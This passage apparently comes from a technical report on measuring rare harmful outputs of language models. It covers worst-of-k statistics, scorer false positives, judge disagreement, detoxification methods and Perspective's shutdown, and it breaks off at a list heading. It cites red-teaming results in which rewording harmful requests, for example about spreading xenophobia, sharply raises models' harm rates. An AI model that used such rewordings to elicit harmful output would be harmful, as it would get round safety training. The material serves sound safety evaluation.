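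To estimate the within-prompt part, a tester computes the variance of each prompt's scores, dividing by k − 1, and averages these variances over prompts. To estimate the between-prompt part, the tester takes the variance of the prompt averages and subtracts 1/k of the within-prompt part. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be too high, because the prompt averages also vary by chance.

With one sample per prompt, variation between runs can't be separated from variation between prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), which rewords test questions to see how much the results change, divides the variance among question difficulty, wording, and run-to-run variation. But it ran each wording only once, so its estimate of the wording effect includes run-to-run variation, and the paper treats that estimate as an upper limit.

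The shares of variance due to repeated sampling and to the prompt depend on what the tester scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the answers were, and the prompt for 36.4%. For the number of ideas in each answer, repeated sampling accounted for 33.7% and the prompt for 4.2%. Even 10.6% of the variance is a sizeable spread, since it corresponds to a standard deviation about a third of the total standard deviation.

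### When the deviation adds nothing

If the scorer returns only harmful (1) or harmless (0), the within-prompt standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's harm rate. Reporting it alongside the harm rate therefore adds no information. It can't replace the harm rate either, because it is 0.14 for harm rates of both 2% and 98%.

Over a whole set of prompts, the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the mean harm rate, so it is the same for every model with that mean. Models B and C differ in how much of this variance is within prompts and how much is between them, but the at-least-one rate at k = 2 contains the same information, as shown in the third section.

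Measures of consistency have the same ambiguity. *The Instability of Safety* found that the average share of prompts whose label flipped between samples rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, and it recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical. This is sound advice for requests that a model usually refuses, but lowering the temperature can increase harm when the model usually complies. Suppose a model complies with a request 60% of the time at temperature 1, and its first token determines whether it complies. With greedy decoding, it would comply every time, so the label would stop flipping but every answer would be harmful.

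### The deviation beside expected maximum toxicity

RealToxicityPrompts reports a standard deviation of 0.22 for GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts. Readers can easily mistake this for the spread among the 25 outputs of a typical prompt. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which uses the same test to study safety training data, encourages this mistake by describing its own figures as "standard deviations over 25 generations".

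The 0.22 is almost certainly the standard deviation of the maximums across prompts. Gehman and colleagues write only that they estimate the expected maximum "with a mean and standard deviation", without specifying what the deviation is taken over. But each prompt has just one maximum, so the mean must be taken over prompts, and the deviation presumably is too. Also, 0.22 is far too large to be the standard error of the mean.

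Even when read correctly, the standard deviation is a poor measure of how much prompts differ. The highest score in 25 samples depends partly on chance, so the maximums would vary even if every prompt carried the same risk. Model B's prompts are all identical, but in a test with k = 25 about 40% of them would have a maximum of 1 and the rest a maximum of 0, giving a standard deviation of 0.49. The same calculation gives 0.14 for model C, whose prompts differ as much as possible for the same mean.

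### Predicting the worst of k from the mean and deviation

When the scores for a prompt roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the expected worst-of-k score is the mean plus a fixed number of within-prompt standard deviations. That number is the average of the normal curve's quantiles, with quantile q given the weight k·q^(k−1) from the second section:

| k | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
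| Standard deviations above the mean | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.51 |

The worst of 25 samples falls on average at the 96th percentile, which for normally distributed scores is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected score is higher, at 1.97 standard deviations, because normal quantiles rise more and more steeply near the top. A maximum above the 96th percentile therefore raises the average score by more than a maximum the same number of percentile points below it lowers the average.

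Suppose training changes a model's mean score from 0.20 to 0.25 and its within-prompt standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Within-prompt standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Worst-of-3 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Worst-of-25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Worst-of-100 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Outputs scoring above 0.25 | 31% | 50% |
| Outputs scoring above 0.40 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

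The typical output has become worse, but the worst-of-25 score has improved. The trained model looks safer when k is 4 or more and more toxic when k is 3 or less. This change is good if harm begins at 0.40, but bad if mildly rude replies already drive users away, so a tester who publishes only the worst-of-25 score hides the decline in the typical output.

The calculation should use the within-prompt standard deviation. In the example with two prompts, the mean is 0.4 and the within-prompt deviation is 0.1, so the predicted worst-of-25 is 0.60. Using the total deviation of 0.22 would give 0.84, which is too high because the total deviation includes differences between prompts, and these don't occur when one prompt is repeated.

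The normal curve often fits toxicity scores poorly, since they cluster near zero with a few much higher. For model B, the rule predicts a worst-of-25 score of 0.30, which is too low, as the true value is 0.40. If B's harm rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, the rule would predict 0.06, which is too high, as the true value would be 0.02. At a harm rate of 50%, it would predict 1.48, which is impossible because the maximum score is 1.

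A looser rule works for any shape. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected worst-of-k score is at most

mean + standard deviation × (k − 1)/√(2k − 1)

For k = 25, the multiplier is 24/7, or 3.43. A prompt's mean and standard deviation therefore tell a reader only that its expected worst-of-25 lies between the mean and the mean plus 3.43 standard deviations. For model B, that is between 0.02 and 0.50. The range is wide because the standard deviation rises with unusually mild outputs as well as unusually severe ones. If 98% of outputs score 1 and 2% score 0, the standard deviation is 0.14, the same as B's, but it is due to the harmless outputs.

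### Reading the three measures together

The number of distinct answers shows whether a model keeps giving the same answer, which neither the maximum nor the standard deviation can show. Together, the three figures narrow down how the model is behaving on a prompt. The table applies to one prompt at a time, because an average over many prompts can combine prompts that belong in different rows.

| Worst-of-25 | Within-prompt deviation | Distinct answers | Likely reading |
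|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Many | Varied, mild answers, which is the best result for a request such as "write a story" |
| Low | Low | Few | One mild stock answer or a refusal, which suits a harmful request or a factual question but is a fault in a story |
| High | High | Many | A mixture of mild and severe outputs, as with model B; the mean shows how common the severe ones are |
| High | High | Few | A handful of stock answers, at least one of them severe, so the developer has a specific answer to remove |
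| High | Low | Many | Severe answers nearly every time, in different forms |
| High | Low | Few | One severe stock answer, which a single sample would usually have found |

If the maximum is low, the standard deviation must also be low. When every score lies between 0 and 0.1, for example, the deviation cannot exceed about 0.05. But a single output that scores 1 raises the deviation to 0.2 when the other 24 score 0.

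The second row covers both refusals and genuine answers that never vary, so a tester should record refusals separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks models survey questions about values, ten times each. If a model gives fewer than two usable answers to a question, the study marks the standard deviation as undefined. Zero would have made a model that refuses to answer look like one with a perfectly stable opinion.

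### Equal averages with different spreads

A study of mathematical reasoning has published best-of-k and worst-of-k for the same trained models, which makes it possible to split the variance of real results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning. The model keeps changing during such training, so some of the answers it learns from come from a version that is already out of date. The researchers compared ways of discarding stale answers:

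- TRM discards an answer if the probability of any one token has changed too much.
- GeoMean averages the changes over the answer, so increases and decreases can cancel out.
- CARM, the new method, averages the sizes of the changes, so they cannot cancel.

Each model gave 16 answers to each of 90 problems from three years of the AIME competition. Here worst-of-k means that all k answers are correct, so a high figure is good.

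| Method | One answer correct | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70.4% | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| TRM | 74.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% |
| GeoMean | 74.0% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| CARM | 77.5% | 91.3% | 52.6% |

TRM and GeoMean have the same average accuracy, but TRM solves more problems at least once, while GeoMean is more reliable on the problems it can solve. Both have a total variance of about 0.19, which follows from the mean. The published figures for k = 2 imply that less of this variance is within problems for GeoMean (about 0.063) than for TRM (about 0.075). If wrong answers were harmful, both models would have a harm rate of 26%, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 samples would be 52% for TRM and 50% for GeoMean.

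These gaps are small. The 2.4-percentage-point difference in the middle column is about two problems out of 90. CARM leads in every column, but its one-answer accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 77.5% when only its cut-off changed. Zhang and colleagues also chose each model's best training step by its score on the same competition problems, which favours lucky results.

The last two columns come from resampling the 16 answers with replacement. A problem with 15 correct answers out of 16 therefore counts as 0.36 of a success in the last column, although one of its answers was wrong. As a result, the table overstates the share of problems with 16 correct answers and understates the share with at least one correct answer.

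### What a clean result from a collapsed model proves

If a tester samples a model at random 25 times and every answer is harmless, the 95% upper bound on its rate of toxic answers at that prompt and those settings is 11%. The bound is the same for a collapsed model that repeats one answer as for a varied one, because each sample is still a separate observation.

The objection is right about greedy decoding, where 25 copies of an answer do amount to one observation.

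The bound does not extend to other wordings of the prompt. The rewritten requests that Angell and colleagues tested show how much wording matters, and the table gives more of their randomly chosen examples.

| Subject of the request | Model | Harm rate, original wording | Harm rate, worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 0.14% |
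| Making someone feel inferior because of gender | Qwen2.5-7B | estimated at 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

In the third row, a worst-of-25 test would find harm about once in 43,000 tests with the original wording and in 99.5% of tests with the worst rewrite. The original asks for the best way to spread such beliefs, and the rewrite asks how they can be "most potently spread".

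Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, but Angell and colleagues also drew ordinary samples from the worst rewrites and got similar rates. Some rewrites are harsher than the originals. For example, the rewrite that drew harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B 14% of the time is about ways to "degrade" someone, which is stronger than making them feel inferior. A small shift in meaning may therefore explain part of some jumps, but it hardly explains the one in the third row.

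Even when a model gives varied answers, a clean result at one wording leaves other wordings untested. Angell and colleagues did not measure variety, so their results cannot show whether 25 different harmless answers are better evidence about other wordings than 25 identical ones. Testing more wordings is the direct remedy for both kinds of model.

The collapsed model deserves less trust at other decoding settings. Suppose it gives one harmless answer 99.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time, and a single token decides between them. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the harmful answer's share to 3.1%, and the chance of seeing it in 25 samples rises from 2.5% to 54%. Now suppose a varied model chooses among 1,000 equally likely answers, one of which is harmful. Its harm rate is also 0.1%, so the same bound applies to it at temperature 1, but its rate stays at 0.1% at any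 temperature because equal probabilities remain equal.

Drawing more samples at temperature 1 would not reveal this difference. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that repetition reduces random error, but the effect of a fixed choice such as temperature shrinks only when the tester averages over several alternatives.

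Later training can also bring back answers that a collapsed model has almost stopped giving. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how similar a model's outputs are to one another with how similar the target outputs are. It reports that supervised fine-tuning can bring the two closer, making narrow models more varied and overly varied ones narrower. Klypa and Cherednichenko found that variety narrowed after supervised fine-tuning, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the model and the data. The 2026 paper concerns diversity in general and does not show that harmful answers return. Still, fine-tuning a collapsed model on more varied text changes its distribution of outputs, so an earlier clean test no longer applies.

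### Does removing toxicity reduce variety?

In principle, removing rare harmful outputs barely reduces variety. Suppose 2% of the outputs for a prompt are harmful. Deleting them and rescaling the rest makes each harmless output about 2% more likely and leaves the proportions among them unchanged. The KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.98, or 0.02. Narrowing the model to one kind of answer that it used to give 10% of the time produces a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.3, more than 100 times as much. If detoxification greatly reduces variety, the method is removing much more than the harmful outputs.

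Real methods cannot delete exactly the harmful outputs. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the probability of each token while the model writes. It uses two small helper models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones, and makes the new probability proportional to

P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

where α sets the strength. With α at 1.5, a token that the anti-expert considers three times as likely as the expert does keeps 19% of its weight before rescaling. This can also suppress harmless sentences that happen to use words common in abuse.

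When Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts on GPT-2, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.0%. They first set α to 2.0, but the text was repetitive, so they lowered it to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeating words. That repetition was within single outputs, and the study did not measure variety between outputs.

The study also sampled only one continuation per prompt, so it has no worst-of-k result. If it had covered 1,000 prompts and found no toxic output, the average harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples could be as high as 7%. On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of subtler hateful statements, 1.5% of the steered outputs were toxic. The study reports no rate for plain GPT-2 on those prompts, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped there.

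Another set of results shows a loss of fluency. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports figures at several strengths for RAD, a method that steers each token towards less toxic text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means that the writing has become less natural.

| RAD strength | Average highest toxicity in three trials | Perplexity |
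|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 3.79 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 3.78 |
| 75 | 0.027 | 4.16 |
| 300 | 0.020 | 7.91 |
| 500 | 0.019 | 11.93 |

Most of the reduction comes with little increase in perplexity, while the last small gains raise it much more. But perplexity does not measure variety, since a model that always writes the same fluent sentence has a low perplexity. The test also ran at temperature 0.1, where repeated outputs differ little anyway.

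*Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which removes toxicity from the training data, comes closer to a joint test by listing the at-least-one rate, expected maximum toxicity and a diversity score in the same table. However, it bases its conclusion that the training did not cause mode collapse in GPT2-XL on the content of generated texts, and shows five random examples. If those five came from different prompts, model D would pass the same inspection even though it produces only one fixed text per prompt. The detoxified model also wrote shorter texts, which leave less room for a toxic word. Shorter texts cannot explain the whole improvement, because toxic words also became rarer per thousand tokens.

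*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a training method meant to make rare bad answers less likely without lowering the average reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly penalises a bad answer only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. RePULSe trains a second model to find bad answers that the first might still give, then makes the first less likely to give them.

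In a small experiment, a model completed the words "This man is a" with only two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly lowered this probability and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it. All the methods earned nearly the same average reward, so the researchers could not have detected the difference from the average.

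They then trained models with 135 million and about a billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, and counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. RePULSe balanced average performance and the rate of bad outputs better than the other methods, especially where bad outputs were already rare. It needs about twice the computation per update, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. With a weaker KL penalty, which lets training run longer before it levels off, the other methods did better when they had twice as many updates.

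Zhao and colleagues include the penalty partly to preserve diversity, but they don't measure diversity in their main results. In the smaller model's training, the penalty was 0.2 times the KL divergence. Narrowing to one kind of answer that the original model gave 10% of the time would incur a penalty of 0.46 points, on a reward scale that runs from about −7 to 7. A modest gain in reward could outweigh that, so the penalty alone does not guarantee that the trained models' answers stayed varied. Counting the distinct harmless answers to the same prompts before and after training would show whether they did.

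### When low variety is wanted

Safety training is meant to remove some variety. If someone asks for help with a fraud, the ideal result is 25 refusals, and their wording hardly matters. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by whether variety helps or hurts. The goal is consistency for factual questions and safety rules, and variety in creative work and in how a model portrays different groups of people.

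One question can call for both agreement and variety. In Dhingra's example, a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on the medical facts and never suggest a dangerous dose, but they should offer a range of treatments. A tester needs to count changes of treatment and changes of dose separately, because a single count of distinct answers would mix useful differences with alarming ones.

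Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem. Suppose one model gives 1 distinct answer in 10 samples to each harmful request and 9 to each request for a story, and another does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model averages 5, though the first behaves as its developer would want and the second has a fault on each kind of prompt. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect toxicity score, with no spread and one distinct answer on every prompt. That is the right result for harmful requests, so only the story prompts would reveal the fault.

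## How scorer errors and test settings change the result

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect toxicity score only if the scorer makes no mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a small Llama model is asked to insult Asian students and instead calls the user xenophobic. Perspective scored this refusal 0.548, above the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5. A death threat from a Llama model with the same training scored 0.571.

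A false alarm like this barely changes an average, but it can determine a worst-of-k result. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful and a scorer wrongly flags 1% of its outputs. The measured harm rate is about 1%, however many samples the tester draws. But with 25 samples per prompt, the scorer flags at least one output for about 22% of prompts (1 − 0.99²⁵). The table shows the share of harmless prompts with at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent and equally likely on every prompt.

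| False-positive rate | k = 1 | k = 25 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.025% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of prompts, a scorer needs a false-positive rate below 0.04% at k = 25 and below one in a million at k = 10,000. Under the 3/n rule for clean samples, confirming the lower rate would take about 3 million harmless outputs with no false alarms, far more than people could label. Real errors tend to cluster on certain prompts, so the same average error rate affects fewer prompts, just as uneven harm rates lower the at-least-one rate.

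Missed harm lowers the at-least-one rate. If a scorer has no false alarms but misses half of all harmful outputs, a model with a 2% harm rate on every prompt gets a rate of 0.22 at k = 25 instead of 0.40. A completely harmless model gets the same 0.22 from a scorer with a 1% false-positive rate, so a reader could not tell the two models apart from the published figure alone.

### Why the worst output is usually overscored

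Scorers that return a number can also rate each output slightly too high or too low. These errors mostly cancel in an average, but picking the highest score favours outputs that the scorer rated too high.

Suppose a prompt's outputs have an average severity of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the scorer adds an error that also has a standard deviation of 0.10. If both follow a normal curve, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the highest of 25 scores averages 0.48, which is 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. On average, half of the excess over 0.20 is scorer error, so the output with the highest score has a true severity of only 0.34. The most severe of the 25 outputs has an average true severity of 0.40, and it is often not the one with the highest score.

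If a second scorer with independent errors rates only the selected output, its scores will average 0.34. This is an unbiased estimate of that output's severity, but it is lower than the true worst-of-25 figure. In this example, the true figure lies between the two scorers' averages. Increasing k doesn't help, because the largest error grows along with the largest severity.

### The judge in the 10,000-sample experiment

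Angell and colleagues used a judge that the developers of StrongREJECT had fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, a small model. The judge's instructions, printed in the appendices, tell it to imagine being a malicious user and grade how far the answer helps. Under these instructions, a legal disclaimer does not count as a refusal if useful information follows. The appendices also include examples of graded answers, but no error rate or comparison with human labels for the answers in this experiment. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

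False positives spread evenly across requests cannot explain the curves, though errors concentrated on certain requests could explain more. For Llama-3.1-8B, a uniform false-positive rate of 1.35 in 10,000 would be enough by itself to produce the measured 74.0% of requests with a harmful answer. But the same rate would flag only 1.3% of requests within 100 samples, whereas the judge flagged 11% on the 100-request subset. For Qwen2.5-7B, the equivalent calculation predicts 1.0%, against a measured 17%.

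The Olmo-3-7B results also limit how high the judge's false-positive rate can be. The judge flagged only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so if it wrongly flags Olmo's harmless answers at a uniform rate, that rate can't be much above 2 in 100,000. If the judge makes no more false alarms on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, false alarms account for at most 17.9 percentage points of the 74.0% of Llama's requests that it flagged, and at least 56% of Llama's requests got a truly harmful answer.

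That assumption may not hold, because judges can be less reliable on one model's answers than on another's. In *The Instability of Safety*, Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled identical answers more than once, and its labels differed for 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures don't transfer directly, because Haiku is a different judge and some of the disagreements concern partial compliance.

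Importance sampling and ordinary sampling used the same judge, so their agreement does not show that the judge was right. People could check this with little effort by reading the flagged answers to Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 230 flagged requests, stopping at the first truly harmful answer for each. The share of requests they confirmed would be a firm lower limit on the at-least-one rate in those samples.

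### Human review and second scorers

Human review is practical because harm is rare. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with 25 outputs each, a true harm rate of 0.1%, and a scorer that catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The scorer flags about 270 of the 25,000 outputs, 20 of them correctly. People can read those 270 in a day or so and remove the false alarms. They would also need to read a random sample of unflagged outputs to look for harmful ones the scorer missed, though a small sample would rarely contain any.

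Adding a second automatic scorer can reduce false alarms. If each scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and their errors are independent, both flag the same harmless output only 0.01% of the time. At k = 25, counting only outputs that both flag would cut the share of harmless prompts with a false alarm from 22% to 0.25%. In practice, scorers share many errors, so the reduction is smaller, and requiring both to agree also misses more toxic outputs.

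High overall agreement between two scorers can hide disagreement about severe outputs. In The Instability of Safety, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 answers, but most of the matching labels were refusals. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's labels for the 2,915 answers that Haiku labelled as full compliance.

| Llama 3.1 70B's label | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
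| Full compliance | 1,417 | 49% |
| Partial compliance | 558 | 19% |
| Refusal | 940 | 32% |

Counting only answers that both judges labelled as full compliance would lower the rate from 8.3% to 4.0%. The study had no human labels, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate.

In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, Perspective agreed with a second classifier, ToxicBert, on 96.1% of decisions. But measured against the majority vote of three researchers, its precision was 0.53 and its recall 0.64, so nearly half of the replies it flagged were false alarms and it missed about a third of the toxic ones. The paper still describes Perspective as accurate enough for its purposes. For worst-of-k, however, a precision of 0.53 is a serious problem because the result for a prompt can depend on one flag.

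Haiku judged the outputs at its default temperature of 1, so it could give the same text different labels. Greedy decoding makes a judge's labels more consistent, but the judge can still repeat the same error.

### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can correct the measured harm rate. Let s be the true-positive rate, the share of harmful outputs that the scorer flags, and f the false-positive rate. If p is the true harm rate, the scorer flags harmful outputs at a rate of ps and harmless ones at a rate of (1 − p)f. Adding these and solving for p gives

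p = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f)

If a scorer flags 80% of harmful outputs (s) and 1% of harmless ones (f), and it flags 2.58% of all outputs, the true harm rate is (0.0258 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 2%.

This formula applies to single outputs and gives a wrong answer if used on an at-least-one rate. If every prompt in the example has the same harm rate, the scorer flags at least one of 25 outputs for 48% of prompts. Putting 48% into the formula gives 59%, but the true rate is 40%.

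The at-least-one rate needs its own correction. If the scorer catches all harm, an output goes unflagged only if it is harmless and escapes a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Over k independent outputs, the false alarms multiply the chance of a clean prompt by (1 − f)^k, whatever the prompt's harm rate. Dividing by this factor removes their effect:

corrected at-least-one rate = 1 − (1 − measured rate)/(1 − f)^k

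With a measured rate of 0.48, f = 1% and k = 25, the formula gives 0.33, which is below the true 0.40 because the scorer also misses a fifth of the harmful outputs. When a scorer misses harmful outputs, the formula gives a lower limit on the true rate however harm is spread over the prompts, as long as f is the same for every prompt.

Both corrections become unstable when harm is rare. In the earlier test, the true harm rate is 0.1% and the scorer flags 1.08% of outputs. If the tester estimates f from 1,000 outputs known to be harmless, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. An estimate of 0.7% would give a corrected harm rate of 0.48%, nearly five times the true rate, and an estimate of 1.3% would give an impossible −0.28%. Reducing the corrected rate's relative error to 20% would take about 400,000 harmless outputs with reliable labels. Reading the 270 flagged outputs would achieve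 nearly the same precision, so human review is the better remedy in this case.

At k = 10,000, a small difference in the false-positive rate f has a large effect. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, the second formula gives 29% if f is one in 10,000 and 57% if f is one in 20,000.

### Perspective's accuracy and biases

Perspective was less accurate on machine-written text than on human writing. It agreed with Gehman and colleagues 80% of the time on GPT-2 outputs and 88% of the time on 100 web documents. The correlation between its scores and their judgments was 0.65 for GPT-2 and 0.83 for the web documents.

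Gehman and colleagues interpreted the scores as probabilities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They report that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the service normalised its scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.7 would mean a 70% chance of toxicity only in a similar mixture. If 4% of a model's outputs are toxic, Bayes' rule gives an output with that score about a 9% chance of being toxic, assuming the scorer behaves the same way on both sets.

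Toxicity classifiers make more errors on some subjects than on others. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that they overscore text in African American English and harmless mentions of minorities, such as "I'm a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers on or using Perspective and report that it flagged reclaimed slurs too often and missed hate that relied on background knowledge. In one study they cite, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

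Taking the maximum over k outputs widens gaps in the scorer's false-positive rate between groups of prompts. If the rate is 1% on most prompts and 5% on prompts about gay people, the average share of outputs wrongly flagged differs by four percentage points. At k = 25, the scorer wrongly flags at least one output for 22% of prompts in the first group and 72% in the second. A developer who used these results to choose prompts for safety training might teach the model to avoid discussing gay people.

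Hartmann and colleagues also criticise the use of Perspective to label training data and then grade the resulting models. If the scorer rates a dialect as toxic, a detoxification method that suppresses the dialect gets a better grade. Taking more samples cannot reveal this error, because it affects both the training labels and the test scores.

### The same text, scored again

Perspective also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, though their table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Many of the prompts no longer rated toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", so the newer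 version may have corrected some of the earlier overscoring. Even if the newer version is more accurate, its results cannot be compared with the old ones.

HELM had added models at different times, so its table mixed scores from different versions of the Perspective toxicity scorer. In April 2023, researchers rescored the same outputs for all 37 models. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, which caused 21 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 34th to 23rd place on that second measure.

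Rescoring lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a mitigation method published only a few months earlier, from 0.332 to 0.236. That drop of 0.096 is larger than many differences between methods. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones could have reported an improvement that came entirely from the change in the scorer.

Rescoring also changes which prompts count as toxic, which can raise the average score of both groups. Suppose two toxic prompts have worst-of-k scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and one non-toxic prompt has 0.3. If rescoring moves the first prompt into the non-toxic group, the toxic group's average rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and the non-toxic group's from 0.3 to 0.45, although no output has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues found that toxicity measures increased when they updated the prompt scores as well as the output scores, especially for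 toxic prompts. Researchers who kept the 2020 grouping but used new output scores therefore made models look less toxic than a consistent comparison would have.

### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw has accepted no new users since February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool before the December shutdown. No single standard has taken its place. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main alternatives:

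- Detoxify is open, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it rates swearing as toxic whatever the tone. (It is also the scorer whose scores saturated in Zhou's study.)
- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so it can change without notice as Perspective did.
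- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models that take a written policy as part of their input. A tester can keep a fixed copy, but two testers with different policies are measuring different things.

They conclude that no available classifier has both reproducible scores and a clear definition of what it measures. For new tests, they recommend human labels where possible, either alone or with calibrated open-weight classifiers.

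They have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A tester can run a new scorer on the same texts to see how its scores differ, but most of these texts are not outputs of the model under test. Testers who still have access could score a sample of their model's outputs with both scorers before the shutdown. Converting an old worst-of-k figure by a simple ratio would be unwise, because the two scorers may select different outputs as the worst.

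### Temperature, length, prompts and training seed

Even with a perfect scorer, results would depend on the test settings. For example, changing the temperature can change how models rank. The table gives the share of prompts in *The Instability of Safety* whose label changed across five answers.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
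| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen3 is the least consistent model at temperature 0, and Llama is the least consistent at temperature 1. Some of the changes at temperature 0 are judge errors, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5. The study found its lowest compliance rate at temperature 1, possibly because the answers were less coherent, so more variation did not mean more harm on average. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harm rate of fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral models. A tester therefore cannot assume that a higher temperature will reveal more harm. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting users can choose.

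Longer outputs are more likely to contain toxic text. If, for illustration, each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 1% chance of being toxic, 25 samples per prompt would produce at least one toxic output for 22% of prompts at 20 tokens per sample, and for 92% at 200 tokens. The real increase would be smaller because toxic passages cluster. The scorer may also have a length limit. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that its published documentation does not mention. This would hardly matter for the 20-token outputs of RealToxicityPrompts, but the last three quarters of a 2,000-character answer would go unscored.

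The choice of prompts can affect the result more than any other part of the test. Angell and colleagues repeated their 100-sample test with the riskiest of 25 rewrites of each request. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rewrites were chosen for their high estimated risk, so the increases show how much wording can change the result, not the effect of an average rewrite.

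The mix of subjects in the test set has a similar effect. Of the 876 prompts in The Instability of Safety, keyword matching identified 112 as copyright requests, which had a compliance rate of 45.9%. These requests contribute almost six percentage points to the average compliance rate across all prompts. A test set without them would make the model look much safer, although many testers would consider reproducing a song less serious than helping with a crime.

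A model's training also depends on a random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through the data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of that range may come from random sampling of the answers, since a single trained model also gave different results when the researchers repeated the test.

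This is an average rate, and Fraser and colleagues did not report worst-of-k results by seed. Drawing more samples from one trained model does not show how a model trained with another seed would have turned out. Testing one released model is enough to support a claim about that model, but a tester who claims that a training method makes models safer needs to train several models with it.

### What to report with a worst-of-k figure

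Another tester can reproduce a worst-of-k figure only if the report gives the following details:

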